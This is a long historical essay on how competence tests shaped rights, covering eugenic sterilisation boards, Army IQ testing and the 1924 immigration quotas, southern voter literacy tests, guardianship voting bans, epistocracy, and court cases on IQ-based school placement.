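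The study is fairly good evidence that race affected where sterilisations happened, but much weaker evidence of a plan to "breed out" black residents who were not working. The surplus measure contains no employment records, so a county with more black residents than its poverty rate predicted had a surplus even if all of them had jobs. The poverty rates date from 1969, after the operations. County totals also don't show who filed a petition or why. Black families were joining the welfare rolls in these years, and prejudiced caseworkers acting separately could have produced the same totals as a central policy. A few zealous local offices could also have produced them, since Mecklenburg County accounted for 267 of the 2,163 operations while Clay County had none.

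Darity defends the word "genocide" by citing the United Nations definition, which includes measures to prevent births within a group. That definition also requires intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, and evidence of that intent would have to come from petitions, minutes and correspondence.

### How the boards became open to capture

Nobody at the Alberta board's meetings had the job of arguing against an operation. In 1950 the heads of the Ponoka hospital and the training school asked whether they should discuss approved operations with patients or parents, and the board left the decision to them. At the same meeting it considered a father's objection to his son's sterilisation. It told the superintendent to try to convince the father and, if he insisted on taking the boy home, to warn him that he would be responsible for any trouble that followed. The son had the operation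 four months later. The Act also purported to protect everyone involved from lawsuits, which discouraged later challenges.

The board met in closed session, and its published annual reports gave little beyond the number of cases and operations, so outsiders had little means of checking its decisions. Grekul and colleagues think that prosperity, a deferential press and a weak Catholic Church also limited criticism for decades. In 1969 the press reported that several sterilised women had asked doctors to restore their fertility, in requests described as "surprisingly articulate". Two professors at the University of Alberta then examined the Act and called it "a disgrace to the whole of Canada". A new government repealed the Act in 1972.

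The bodies that brought cases often benefited from the result, while the patient suffered the harm. A training school had fewer pregnancies to deal with. A welfare department could expect fewer children on relief, which gave it a financial reason to petition, unrelated to heredity or a client's IQ.

Some board members also belonged to the services that sent them cases. North Carolina's five-member board included the Commissioner of Public Welfare and the chief medical officers of two state hospitals. Alberta's board had no power under the Act to collect research material, but it helped le Vann with his research by ordering testicular biopsies on at least fifteen males with Down syndrome. Some lost a testicle, although doctors already generally regarded such patients as sterile. Margaret Thompson, a geneticist on the board, advised le Vann on how to take the samples and expressed interest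 in the tissue for her own work. At Muir's trial, she defended sterilising such boys as making "assurance doubly sure".

The score probably made all this easier. If a doctor merely states that a child is defective, people may ask how he knows, but a score of 64 seems to answer that question. Muir's summary sheet contained good reasons to doubt her score, including her schoolwork, but a board with a few minutes for each case had little chance to ask who had tested her or in what conditions. Because the score came from a separate clinic, it could look like an independent check on the school, even though the school had arranged the test for the hearing.

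### Did the boards do what the legislatures wanted?

The case against the view that the boards were captured is that the politicians got the programme they asked for. George Hoadley, the minister who introduced Alberta's bill, told the legislature that the province needed it if it wanted quality rather than quantity in "the human race". W. W. Cross, the health minister when the government removed the consent requirement, lamented that the board had sterilised hundreds of people when it should have been thousands. Ernest Manning, premier from 1943 to 1968, still supported the board's work without reservation in 1980. North Carolina's legislature had let counties seek to sterilise people outside institutions since 1929, and the state later paid for the board's expansion.

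Legislators chose some of the features that left the boards open to capture. R. Langdon-Down, a British specialist, had warned in the 1920s that a sterilisation law would require proof that each person to be sterilised had an inheritable defect, which medicine could seldom provide. Alberta avoided that difficulty by giving the decision to political appointees outside the courts who had no expertise in genetics.

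This view, that the fault lay in the purpose, explains the number of operations well but the choice of patients less well. British Columbia had a similar law and a population of similar size, yet it sterilised about a tenth as many people as Alberta, although the loss of many of its files makes the comparison rough. Alberta also didn't try to find all the low scorers in the province, as a government serious about inherited intelligence presumably would have. Wahlsten thinks the children at Red Deer were really singled out because they had lost the support of their families. No legislature had voted for the biopsies, or for sterilising a girl whom the school meant to keep.

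Capture therefore convincingly explains part of what happened in Alberta. The case for it is weaker in North Carolina, because the law already allowed the board to turn towards welfare clients and the state encouraged it to do so.

What a remedy should cover depends on whether the board's original purpose was wrong or only its later use for other ends. Muir's damages were high partly because she had normal intelligence and the board had acted outside the law. When Wahlsten wrote, Alberta's courts had not decided what the province owed to people who would have scored low on any test and whom the board had sterilised in accordance with the statute. Their claim was as strong as Muir's if the original purpose was wrong, but weak otherwise. The remaining plaintiffs settled before trial in 1999, so no judge had to decide the question.

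## Did intelligence tests decide who could immigrate?

Unlike the eugenics boards, which ruled on one patient at a time, Congress could shut out whole populations with a single vote. In 1924 it sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe and extended an existing ban on Asians. In the decade before, psychologists had tested immigrants at Ellis Island, in New York harbour, and then recruits in army camps, and some announced that southern and eastern Europeans were less intelligent than other Europeans. Historians and psychologists still disagree about how much those results influenced the law.

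### Goddard at Ellis Island

The campaign to restrict immigration was older than the tests. In *A Less Intelligent Class*, King traces it over almost five decades, from early bans on paupers and "idiots" to the national quotas that took full effect in 1929. Public Health Service doctors had to identify the people these bans covered. One of these doctors, Mullan, wrote in *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (1917) that the average immigrant spent two or three hours on Ellis Island. Goddard sent several of his staff there for two and a half months in 1913.

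*Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (The Survey, 1917) describes how Goddard's psychologists chose the immigrants they studied. Government doctors first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective, and the psychologists then removed the obviously intelligent. From the remaining "average immigrants", the psychologists studied 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians, and later excluded eight children under twelve. They worked through interpreters and relied mainly on the Binet-Simon scale.

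Goddard began with a group of 30 people whose examiner spoke their language. Three tested as normal, two as borderline and 25, or 83%, as feeble-minded. The Survey calls them Russians, but by its own counts they must have been the 30 adult Jews. For the other groups, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island* repeats the psychologist Leon Kamin's figures for feeble-mindedness, which were 80% of Hungarians, 79% of Italians and 87% of Russians.

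Goddard found these results hard to accept, though he wrote that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". He made an easier scale from the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed. More than 40% of the Jewish group failed that too, and the other groups did about as badly. He then decided that the easier scale was too lenient for future American citizens. It shocked him that 60% of the immigrants could define a common object only by its use, such as calling a table "something to eat on".

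These percentages could not describe whole nationalities. The psychologists had removed people from both ends of the range, so nobody could estimate the percentages for all passengers without knowing how many had been removed from each end. The groups were also tiny. Even if the 22 Hungarians had been a random sample, a result of 80% would have had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. And passengers in steerage, the cheapest class, were not a random sample of their countries' populations.

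Goddard knew some of this. In a post defending the early testers, Econlib (2011) quotes his statement that he was not trying to find the percentage of feeble-minded people in any national group. But he largely took back this disclaimer by adding at once, according to Akarinohon's *Henry H. Goddard*, that the figures would need only a fairly small reduction because so few very intelligent immigrants had been left out.

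Goddard's visit probably affected who got in. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914 compared with the previous five years, and his experiment had helped persuade the government doctors that many immigrants were of low intelligence. The rise may also have had other causes. When his staff tried two years later to trace fifty of the people they had studied, they found two and heard from three more. All five were apparently doing well. Goddard argued, correctly, that five cases were too few to contradict his results, but he had no other evidence of how the people he called feeble-minded managed in ordinary life.

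### Testing 1.75 million men

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes formed a committee that included Goddard and Terman to test recruits. In May, the committee took two weeks to devise tests that an examiner could give to a roomful of men at once, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* (2017). By early 1919 the army had tested about 1.75 million men.

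Men who could read and write English took a written test called Alpha. The others took Beta, which examiners explained by pantomime and simple commands. Its seven parts included tracing mazes, counting cubes in a drawing, and drawing what was missing from a picture, such as a pig's tail. Each lasted three minutes or less. The scores became grades from A to D−.

In *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) defend the Army Beta test against Gould, who had argued in *The Mismeasure of Man* that terrified and baffled men could not have shown their intelligence on it. They accept that conditions were often poor. Some men sat the test on the floor of a mess hall or a storage building, and many who failed never got the individual examination they were due. But they found that one complaint Gould cited, from an officer who said men at the back of the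 room could not hear, was the only unfavourable report out of fourteen from that camp. They also found that Beta scores correlated at 0.73 with Stanford-Binet scores.

This is good evidence that Beta ranked men in roughly the same order as other intelligence tests. It doesn't show that the men's birthplaces explained their scores. The army had little need to know whether they did, since it discharged 0.5% of the men tested, sent a little over 1% to labour or training units, and dropped the programme soon after the war.

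### The average adult as a near-moron

The official report, published in 1921, put the average mental age of white draftees at 13.08 years. That was about a year above Goddard's "moron" grade, which ran up to 12, and around half of all recruits scored in that grade or below it.

Terman's IQ formula counted every adult as sixteen, so the typical American's mental age of 13.08 gave an IQ of 100 × 13.08/16 = 82. The average IQ is supposed to be 100, so sixteen was the wrong number to divide by. With 13.08 as the divisor, a man with a mental age of 12 has an IQ of 92 instead of 75. The mental age of nine that Virginia reported for Carrie Buck in 1924 gives an IQ of 69 instead of 56.

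Many readers chose to believe that Americans were dull. In October 1922 the psychologist Horace English complained in *Is America Feeble-minded?* that the critic H. L. Mencken had misquoted an article by Cornelia James Cannon in *The Atlantic*. According to English, Mencken gleefully concluded that he had underestimated American stupidity. The white supremacist Lothrop Stoddard put the average American's mental age at fourteen and used that figure to argue for rule by a racial elite.

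That month the journalist Walter Lippmann began a series of six articles against such claims. In *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, Lippmann (1922) wrote that Stoddard's statement was as silly as saying that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long. A mental age is the average performance of people of that age, so the average adult cannot score below the adult average. Lippmann traced the standard for fourteen-year-olds to 82 Californian schoolchildren and the standard for adults mainly to 400 people. If the scores of 1.7 million soldiers differed from those of the 400, he thought, the 400 were untypical.

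Terman replied in December with *The Great Conspiracy* (Terman, 1922), an article that was mostly sarcasm. His best factual point was that the average did not depend on his Californian sample. Psychologists had since given the army tests to large groups of ordinary schoolchildren, and on every test the average draftee had scored below the average fourteen-year-old.

So Lippmann was wrong to call the comparison with children nonsense. A fourteen-year-old still at school could easily outscore a man who had left after a few years, but that was no reason to think the man had an immature mind. Terman mentioned that some psychologists wanted to rename the fourteen-year tests "Average Adult", and said this had no bearing on whether his scale was valid. But it mattered a good deal to anyone whom the law graded by mental age, because the labels were still tied to the mental ages Goddard had assigned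 them in 1910, before anyone had tested adults on this scale.

They also disagreed about time limits. Lippmann argued that the army got 4.5% of men in grade A because it had set the limits so that about 5% would finish, and that longer limits would have put more men in that grade. Terman answered that 510 men had taken the test with both normal and double time, and that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.965. That correlation means the men stayed in nearly the same order, but all their scores could still have risen. A better answer was the experimenters' finding that extra time would not have changed many men's ratings much. Lippmann had a point about Beta, though. Warne and colleagues report that its designers shortened the limits because the test had proved too easy, so they did use time to set the level of the scores.

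Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* points out that Lippmann made mistakes. He did not seem to realise that the army tests drew on Terman's scale, and he used their results to discredit that scale while arguing that the army tests were unsound too. He also agreed with Terman that tests could help schools to group pupils. Even so, most observers at the time thought Terman had come off worse, because of his tone. Terman's publishers advised him to withdraw with as few words as possible, and he did. His career did not suffer, as he became president of the American Psychological Association in 1923, and by the end of the decade his school tests were selling hundreds of thousands of copies a year.

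### Brigham's ranking and his retraction

Terman had conceded to Lippmann that the tests measured "native ability plus other things", and that nobody yet knew how much those other things mattered. Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped revise the army tests, was much less cautious. In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), he compared the scores of draftees born in different countries, divided Europeans into "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races, and ranked the Nordics highest. He attributed most of the differences to heredity and concluded that immigration was lowering the nation's intelligence.

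The army had found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. Brigham took this to mean that each wave of arrivals had been of poorer stock than the one before. Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia University, disputed that reading in an article excerpted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. The obvious alternative is that people do better on American tests after years of speaking English and living among Americans. Yerkes's report had suggested another explanation, that successful immigrants were more likely to stay. The army's results cannot separate these explanations, because each man was tested at only one point in his stay.

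Among white draftees with a fourth-grade education, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born on both Alpha and Beta. Among those with an eighth-grade education, the foreign-born scored 1.9 points lower on Beta, out of a possible 118. Warne and colleagues use these figures to show that immigrants could follow the instructions. The figures also count against Brigham's claim of a hereditary gap between immigrants and natives, because such a gap should not nearly vanish among men with equal schooling.

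Black scholars recognized early that such rankings served to promote prejudice. In a 1924 review of Brigham's book, Horace Mann Bond wrote that in many cases the tests had "degenerated into funds for propaganda and encouragement for prejudice" (reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*).

In 1930, six years after the quotas became law, Brigham withdrew his conclusions in print. He acknowledged that he had not accounted for the first language of the men he compared, called his earlier claims "without foundation", and wrote that the whole structure of racial differences he had built on them collapsed. Few early testers retracted so much so plainly.

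### What Congress heard

The Immigration Act of 1924 set each country's yearly quota at 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States at the 1890 census. A country with 50,000 such people could send about 1,000 immigrants a year. Most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived after 1890, so their quotas were very small. Metchik (2024), in *Intelligence testing and immigration legislation*, notes that the law later kept out many Jews trying to escape the Holocaust.

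In 1983 the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched the legislative record and found very little support for Gould and Kamin's view that the tests played an important role in the law's passage. The Act does not mention intelligence tests. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, they report that immigrants' test results came up briefly in the committee hearings, where members mostly ignored or criticised them. The results came up only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, when a critic attacked them and nobody replied. Congress did not call Goddard, Terman or Yerkes to testify, or put their writings in the record. Snyderman and Herrnstein add that the scores of different nationalities overlapped so much that the results might have embarrassed the bill's supporters.

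Psychologists have since restated the older view in a milder form. *Examining Psychology's Contributions to the Belief in Racial Hierarchy* (Faye, Bazar and colleagues, 2021), a review for the American Psychological Association, says that eugenics leaders cited psychological research in testimony to Congress before the Act passed. This is compatible with Snyderman and Herrnstein's findings, because a committee can ignore research that a witness cites. Metchik accepts that the hearings contain no detailed analysis of test results, but thinks that a general belief in biological determinism may well have helped the bill.

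Congressmen had little reason to hide Brigham's influence, though some may have been persuaded by him without saying so. Senator David Reed, who argued for the bill, said openly that future immigrants should be "of the same races as those of us who are already here". Even *The Rise and Fall of the Immigration Act of 1924*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, concedes that much of the debate centred on "often ugly racial rationales". Politicians willing to argue this way in public would surely have quoted a scientific ranking of races if they had thought it would win votes.

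### Laughlin's figures

The House committee on immigration had a eugenics expert, Harry Laughlin, who later testified against Carrie Buck without meeting her. In November 1922 he presented the committee with a study of "social inadequacy" among the foreign-born, printed in *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot* (Laughlin, 1923). The chairman called his data "biologically and statistically thorough, and apparently sound", then asked whether inadequacy meant only mental inadequacy. Laughlin said the term was more general.

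His ranking of nationalities came from counts of people in institutions rather than from test scores. For each type of institution, Laughlin worked out how many inmates a group should have if it were represented in proportion to its numbers, and divided the actual count by that:

quota fulfilment = 100 × actual inmates / (all inmates × group's share of the US population)

If 2% of the population came from one country and the asylums held 10,000 people, Laughlin would expect 200 of them to be from that country, so an actual count of 300 would give it a score of 150%. For crime, he gave Great Britain 38% and north-western Europe as a whole 84%, and he contrasted them with groups that had high scores.

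This method has faults too. Immigrants were mostly adults, while the general population includes children, who seldom end up in prisons or asylums, so the comparison tends to make immigrants look worse. Poverty and police attitudes also affect who is locked up. But these faults differ from those of the army tests, and Laughlin could have made his case to the committee even if intelligence tests had never existed.

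The government also sent him to Europe for six months as the Secretary of Labor's personal representative. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Propose Biological Tests for Immigrants*, he recommended after the trip that America select immigrants on a biological basis, and he planned to report to the House committee.

### Causing a law and lending it authority

Much of the dispute comes from treating racism, eugenics and intelligence testing as one thing. Science for the People's *A History of Eugenics in the Class Struggle* calls the Act perhaps the key triumph of the eugenics movement, and *Eugenics and the Immigration Restriction Movement in the Progressive Era* (Miller, 2023) argues that a campaign led by eugenicists brought about the restrictive laws of 1917, 1921 and 1924. Both could be right even if the tests made no difference. Laughlin is the best example of a eugenicist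 who influenced the committee with data other than intelligence test results.

The tests seem unlikely to have changed what Congress did. Congress had already restricted immigration in 1917 and 1921, before Brigham's book came out. The final text of the law passed the House by 308 votes to 62 and the Senate by 69 to 9, so the tests would have needed to sway a great many members to change the result. Voters were pressing for restriction too. The Congressional Record (1924) lists petitions for the bill from 1,468 people in three Kentucky counties and 930 in one New Jersey county, and another from Pennsylvania that asked for the 1890 census as the base.

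The law's treatment of Asians also doesn't match the test scores. In his reply to Lippmann, Terman had put the average IQ of Portuguese children in California at about 80 and that of Japanese children not far below the white average. Congress nevertheless gave Portugal a quota and barred Japanese immigrants.

Intelligence tests could lend authority to an immigration law without causing it to pass. Brigham's book and the army averages gave educated people a respectable reason to support restrictions that many of them already wanted, and may have made opponents look sentimental. The evidence that the tests had this influence is fair for magazines and popular books but slight for Congress. Snyderman and Herrnstein's search of the record cannot settle how much the wider climate of opinion mattered, because transcripts capture little of it.

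The tests most clearly affected individuals at Ellis Island, where officials could already deport anyone they judged feeble-minded and did so more often after Goddard's visit. Those immigrants were at least judged individually, and a second examination might have corrected a mistake. The quotas were based on birthplace, so a high score did not help an Italian once Italy's places were full. Because the Act did not depend on test results, it did not have to change when Brigham withdrew his findings.

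## What happened when voting depended on a test?

Unlike the immigration quotas of 1924, voting laws in the American South took account of individual ability, at least on paper. Beginning in 1890, seven southern states made people read, write or explain a passage of law before they could register to vote. These literacy and understanding tests belong in this history because they made a political right depend on measured competence, but they were not IQ tests. They had no norms and produced no score, and county officials rather than psychologists gave them.

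### How registrars gave the tests

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Mississippi called a convention in 1890 to find a way around it, and the delegates said so openly. One noted that about 60% of black Mississippians could not read or write, compared with 10% of whites. A plain literacy test would have disenfranchised illiterate whites too. The convention therefore let people who could not read a section of the state constitution register if they could understand it when it was read to them or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. The registrar chose the section and judged the answer, so he could pass any white man he liked.

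By 1892 about 6% of voting-age black men in Mississippi were registered to vote, down from 67% in 1867. The test can't explain the whole fall, because white residents had been using violence and ballot fraud since 1875, and the convention also introduced a poll tax. In 1955 the state began requiring a written interpretation from new applicants but exempted everyone who had registered before 1954, a group that included roughly two-thirds of white adults and one in twenty eligible black adults.

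Application forms from Issaquena County, where two-thirds of the population was black, show that all 150 white people who applied between July 1961 and February 1965 passed at the first attempt. Ninety black people submitted 128 forms, and only nine passed, all after federal investigators had begun asking questions. The registrar gave most white applicants one of three short sections to interpret, such as "All elections by the people shall be by ballot." Nearly half the black applicants got very difficult ones, on subjects like tax exemptions for corporations. One white applicant, who had to interpret a sentence about electing the state senate, wrote only "equible wrights" and passed. Fifteen other white applicants gave almost identical answers, so somebody had presumably told them what to write.

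The test was unfair even when the questions were chosen impartially. In neighbouring Humphreys County, the registrar, G. H. Hood, took questions from the constitution's 286 sections in order, regardless of who was applying. None of the 16 black people who applied from August 1964 to February 1965 passed. Most white voters had registered before the test became compulsory. At a federal hearing, Hood himself declined to interpret the section on corporate taxes.

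In Washington County, applicants drew a fairly easy section from a box, and black witnesses thought the marking was fair. Black registration there was still only about 12%, partly because black schools were worse. Fear also kept black residents from registering. In Humphreys County, no black resident tried to register in the nine years after 1955, when one registration leader was shot dead and another was badly wounded.

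### From the grandfather clause to a national ban

The Supreme Court first objected to exemptions from voter literacy tests. Oklahoma's test of 1910 had a grandfather clause, which excused anyone who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1866, along with that person's descendants. Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *Guinn and Beal v. United States* that only 57 of Oklahoma's 55,684 black residents met this condition in 1900. In 1915 the Court unanimously struck down the clause but left states free to test voters. It could see no reason for choosing a date before the Fifteenth Amendment except to evade that amendment.

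Louise Lassiter challenged that freedom in North Carolina, where applicants had to be able to read and write any section of the state constitution. She argued that the state should not distinguish between literate and illiterate citizens at all, and did not allege racial discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against her in 1959. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Lassiter v. Northampton County Bd. of Elections* reprints the opinion by Justice Douglas, who had called having children a basic civil right in *Skinner*. He conceded that "Illiterate people may be intelligent voters," but thought a state might reasonably want voters who could follow a campaign in newspapers and books.

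Six years later, in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a test that registrars had clearly abused. Louisiana had replaced its grandfather clause with an interpretation test in 1921. Registrars mostly ignored it, because the Democratic Party already kept black voters out of its primary, which in practice decided who took office. After the Court banned white primaries in 1944, the black share of registered voters rose from 0.2% to about 15% by 1956. A legislative committee and its allies in the segregationist Citizens Councils then trained registrars to protect white control, and officials in at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) began using the test. Black registration in those parishes fell from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration grew. The state admitted that its laws gave registrars "no definite and objective standards". Justice Hugo Black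 called the test "a trap" and wrote that registrars had failed black applicants who were better educated than they were.

Suing registrars one at a time was slow. According to the Court's opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), a single case could take 6,000 hours to prepare. Four years of litigation in Dallas County, Alabama, raised black registration from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 adults. In the Voting Rights Act of 1965, Congress stopped relying on case-by-case proof of discrimination. The Act automatically suspended tests in any state or county that had one in November 1964 if fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered or fewer than half voted that year. It also let the federal government send examiners to list eligible voters.

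The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights compared the percentage of voting-age people on the rolls before and after the Act:

| State | Black, before | Black, September 1967 | White, before | White, September 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 69.9% | 91.5% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 93.1% |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% | 96.8% | 83.0% |

Most of these figures are unofficial estimates, and the examiners were responsible for some of the increases. Still, black registration in Mississippi rose ninefold in about two years, far too fast for better schooling to explain, so the old figure can't have measured how many black residents were competent to vote. Before the Act, North Carolina, which required applicants to read and write, had seven times Mississippi's rate of black registration. This suggests the registrars' discretion did more damage than the literacy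 requirement, though violence in Mississippi complicates the comparison.

In 1970 Congress banned such tests throughout the country for five years, and the Court upheld the ban in *Oregon v. Mitchell*. The opinions, in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Oregon v. Mitchell*, contain an argument that applies even to an honestly run test. Justice Black pointed out that children from segregated schools were now old enough to vote, and that a state that had given them a worse education could hardly make their vote depend on what they had learned. Douglas now accepted that radio and television could inform people who couldn't read.

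Congress made the ban permanent in 1975. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Supplemental Provisions*, covers any requirement to show literacy, educational achievement or "knowledge of any particular subject". It is an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could repeal it.

### Who can still lose the vote for mental incapacity

The ban did not end every exclusion based on competence. Federal law lets states deny the vote for "mental incapacity", as the National Disability Rights Network's *Primer on Voting Rights of Individuals Subject to Guardianship* (2023) explains. This usually happens when a judge appoints a guardian to make decisions for an adult. ABA Journal's *Disabled people under guardianship often lose voting rights* reports that a person under guardianship can lose the vote in 39 states and Washington, D.C., and that there is no generally accepted standard for judges to apply.

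The Center for American Progress's *Democracy Denied for Disabled Americans* lists nine states that barred people under guardianship from voting and nine that did not restrict them. Most of the others remove the right to vote only if a court finds that the person lacks the capacity to vote. Edwards's *Inconsistent and Arbitrary Competency Laws Restrict Voter Access for Individuals with Disabilities* counts ten states with no such exclusion.

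Nobody knows how many people these laws affect. The usual estimate is that 1.3 million American adults were under guardianship or a similar arrangement in 2018, but it relies on incomplete state data, and many of those adults could still vote. Missouri removed 10,018 people from its voter rolls for incapacity in about a decade, by far the most of any state, according to APM Reports (2018).

A narrow exclusion is easier to defend than a literacy test, because some people can't understand what an election is or express a choice. But Edwards notes that some judges have asked people to show knowledge of elections and politics, which is very close to what Congress forbids registrars to do. The American Bar Association would remove the vote only from someone who cannot communicate a wish to vote, even with help.

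Recent proposals have mostly failed. Of the bills on guardianship and voting introduced between 2023 and 2025, fifteen would have expanded voting rights and one, in Montana, would have reduced them. None of the sixteen passed. In 2023, Maine's voters rejected a proposal to remove a voting exclusion from their constitution, although a federal court had already found the exclusion invalid.

In November 2026, Virginia's voters approved an amendment narrowing the state constitution's ban on voting by people it had called "mentally incompetent". Garcia (2026), in *Virginia restores the right to vote for people under guardianship*, reports that eight states still bar people under guardianship from voting. Under the wording proposed in 2025, a Virginian loses the vote only if a court finds that he or she lacks "the capacity to understand the act of voting". The amendment also restores the vote to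 people leaving prison after a felony conviction, the only part that WTVR's *Virginia voting rights restoration constitutional amendment passes, AP projects* (2026) mentions.

### Mill's extra votes for the educated

The southern tests were dishonest, but some philosophers have argued in good faith that political power should depend on knowledge. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that nearly all adults should vote, including women, who then had no vote in British parliamentary elections. But he would have excluded anyone who could not copy a sentence and work out a simple proportion in front of the registrar. He thought the state owed everyone the schooling to pass. Where it had failed to provide this, he called the exclusion a hardship that people ought to bear, a position Justice Black rejected in 1970.

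For people who met that minimum, Mill proposed plural voting, in which everyone has at least one vote and better-educated people have more. In an 1859 pamphlet, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He used occupation only as a stand-in for knowledge, so he also wanted voluntary examinations that would let a poor man earn extra votes. But he said the educated must never have enough votes to outvote everyone else.

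Mill later admitted in his *Autobiography* that nobody had supported the idea. He observed that everyone who wanted unequal votes wanted them to favour property rather than knowledge. British graduates did have an extra vote, for separate university seats, until Parliament abolished it in 1948.

### Brennan's case for epistocracy

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, revived the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016). He defends epistocracy, a system in which law gives more political power to people with more political knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

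1. Voters' decisions can cost people their liberty, property or lives, and they bind people who voted the other way.
2. People have a right not to have such decisions imposed on them by an incompetent body, or in an incompetent way. A defendant has a similar right not to be convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence.
3. Electorates often fall short of this standard. One vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and many of those who do are fierce partisans.
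4. Nobody has a basic right to an equal vote that would override this, because a vote is power over other people. Democracy is valuable only for the results it produces.
5. So if some form of epistocracy would produce better results than democracy, we should prefer it.

Brennan's conclusion is conditional, and he recommends small trials first. Many critics reject the fourth premise because they think equal votes express citizens' equal standing, whatever the results. The jury comparison in the second premise is stronger, but it doesn't justify an exam by itself. Courts guard against bad verdicts mainly with rules of evidence and appeals, and they don't test jurors' general knowledge.

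The systems Brennan considers include an exam that people must pass to vote, extra votes of the kind Mill proposed, and an expert council with a veto. Politicians have occasionally suggested similar ideas. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, proposed raising the voting age to 25, except for people who had served in the military or as emergency responders, or who passed the civics test for new citizens.

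The philosopher David Estlund had already raised what he called the demographic objection. He argued that disadvantaged groups would probably be under-represented among the people who passed any test of knowledge, and that those who passed might share biases that their knowledge does not correct. Brennan accepts that in the United States white people, men and richer people do better on average in surveys of political knowledge. He replies that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves, so a group's interests don't depend on its share of the votes. He adds that uninformed votes do little for the people who cast them, and that the remedy for unequal knowledge is to end the injustices behind it.

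There is fairly good evidence that people vote on more than self-interest. But well-meaning voters can be ignorant of other people's lives, and politicians have less reason to listen to people who can't vote. Excluding people from voting also affects who holds office. In the seven southern states that the Voting Rights Act covered, the Commission on Civil Rights counted 963 black elected officials in 1974, compared with well under 100 before the Act.

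Brennan's better answer is a system he calls government by simulated oracle. Everyone votes, takes a quiz on political facts and states their race, income, sex and other demographic details. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had got full marks. This largely meets the complaint about numbers, because no group loses voting weight. But the result depends on the quiz and the statistical model, and few voters could check either.

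The remaining objection is that those in power would write the test. Brennan agrees that southern officials used literacy tests in bad faith, but he doesn't think this discredits every exam. Politicians abuse democratic rules too, for example by drawing electoral districts to suit themselves, so he asks critics to compare a flawed epistocracy with democracy as it really is. He also thinks ordinary citizens can say what a competent voter should know even if they don't know it themselves, so they could choose the standard democratically. In later work he suggests that a randomly selected group might write the questions.

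It is fair to ask for a realistic comparison, and a random panel would be much harder to control than a county registrar. But voters can sometimes remove politicians who abuse ordinary election rules, whereas people who fail a rigged exam lose the vote they would need to change the exam. The eugenics boards were similarly open to capture because their patients had so little power to object.

Louisiana tried an objective test in 1962, after the federal government sued. Each applicant drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of six multiple-choice questions correctly, which left the registrar little to decide. Voters already on the rolls did not have to take it, and most of the white voters among them had registered on far easier terms. The Supreme Court therefore barred the new test in the 21 parishes until everyone there registered again, so that it would apply "alike to all or to none".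 Brennan would want everyone to take the exam, but legislators would have to agree to that, and they were elected by people who never had to pass one.

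## Where did the measurement fail?

An IQ test leaves the examiner much less discretion than a southern registrar had when giving voters a literacy test, so its faults are harder to see. They lie in what the questions measure, in the sample used to set the norms, and in how officials interpret the score. Much of the evidence comes from American schools, whose use of IQ tests two federal judges examined in detail.

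### Two judges and the same tests

In the 1970s, California and Illinois taught children labeled mildly retarded in separate classes. Black families in both states sued, arguing that biased IQ tests had put their children there. Peckham (1979), in *Larry P. v. Riles*, barred California from using the tests to place black children in these classes. Grady (1980), in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon*, let Chicago keep using them. Both cases mainly concerned the Stanford-Binet and the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC).

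In both California and Chicago, a black child was about three times as likely as other children to be in a special class. In 1973–74 black children made up roughly 9% of California's pupils and 25% of those in its special classes. In Chicago in 1978–79 the figures were 62% and 82%.

A mistake could deprive a child of an education. California's handbook for these classes stated that reading, writing and arithmetic were not goals in themselves. In one city, fewer than 20% of the children ever returned to ordinary lessons. Chicago gave its special pupils a diploma that did not qualify them for college.

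Despite the opposite verdicts, the experts agreed that Black children scored about 15 points lower on average, and nearly all accepted that no test measures inborn intelligence. Robert Thorndike, a psychologist testifying for California, said there was "no conceivable way of directly measuring native ability". *Black Americans Reduce the Racial IQ Gap* puts the gap at about 1.1 standard deviations around 1970 and argues from later test samples that it has since narrowed.

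### What Peckham wanted proved

Federal rules required schools to use tests "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used". Peckham therefore asked whether low scores identified black children who could not benefit from ordinary lessons, and concluded that the state had assumed they did without checking. David Wechsler, who devised the WISC, had warned in 1944 that his norms could not be used for black Americans, because he had based them only on white people. Publishers added black children to their samples in the 1970s but left most of the questions alone. They had earlier adjusted the Stanford-Binet to remove differences between boys' and girls' scores, but had never tried to do the same for race.

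The way California chose its tests weakened its case. An official with no expertise in testing drew up the approved list in two months during the summer of 1969, mainly by counting which tests schools already used. He ignored letters from school psychologists who objected to the haste.

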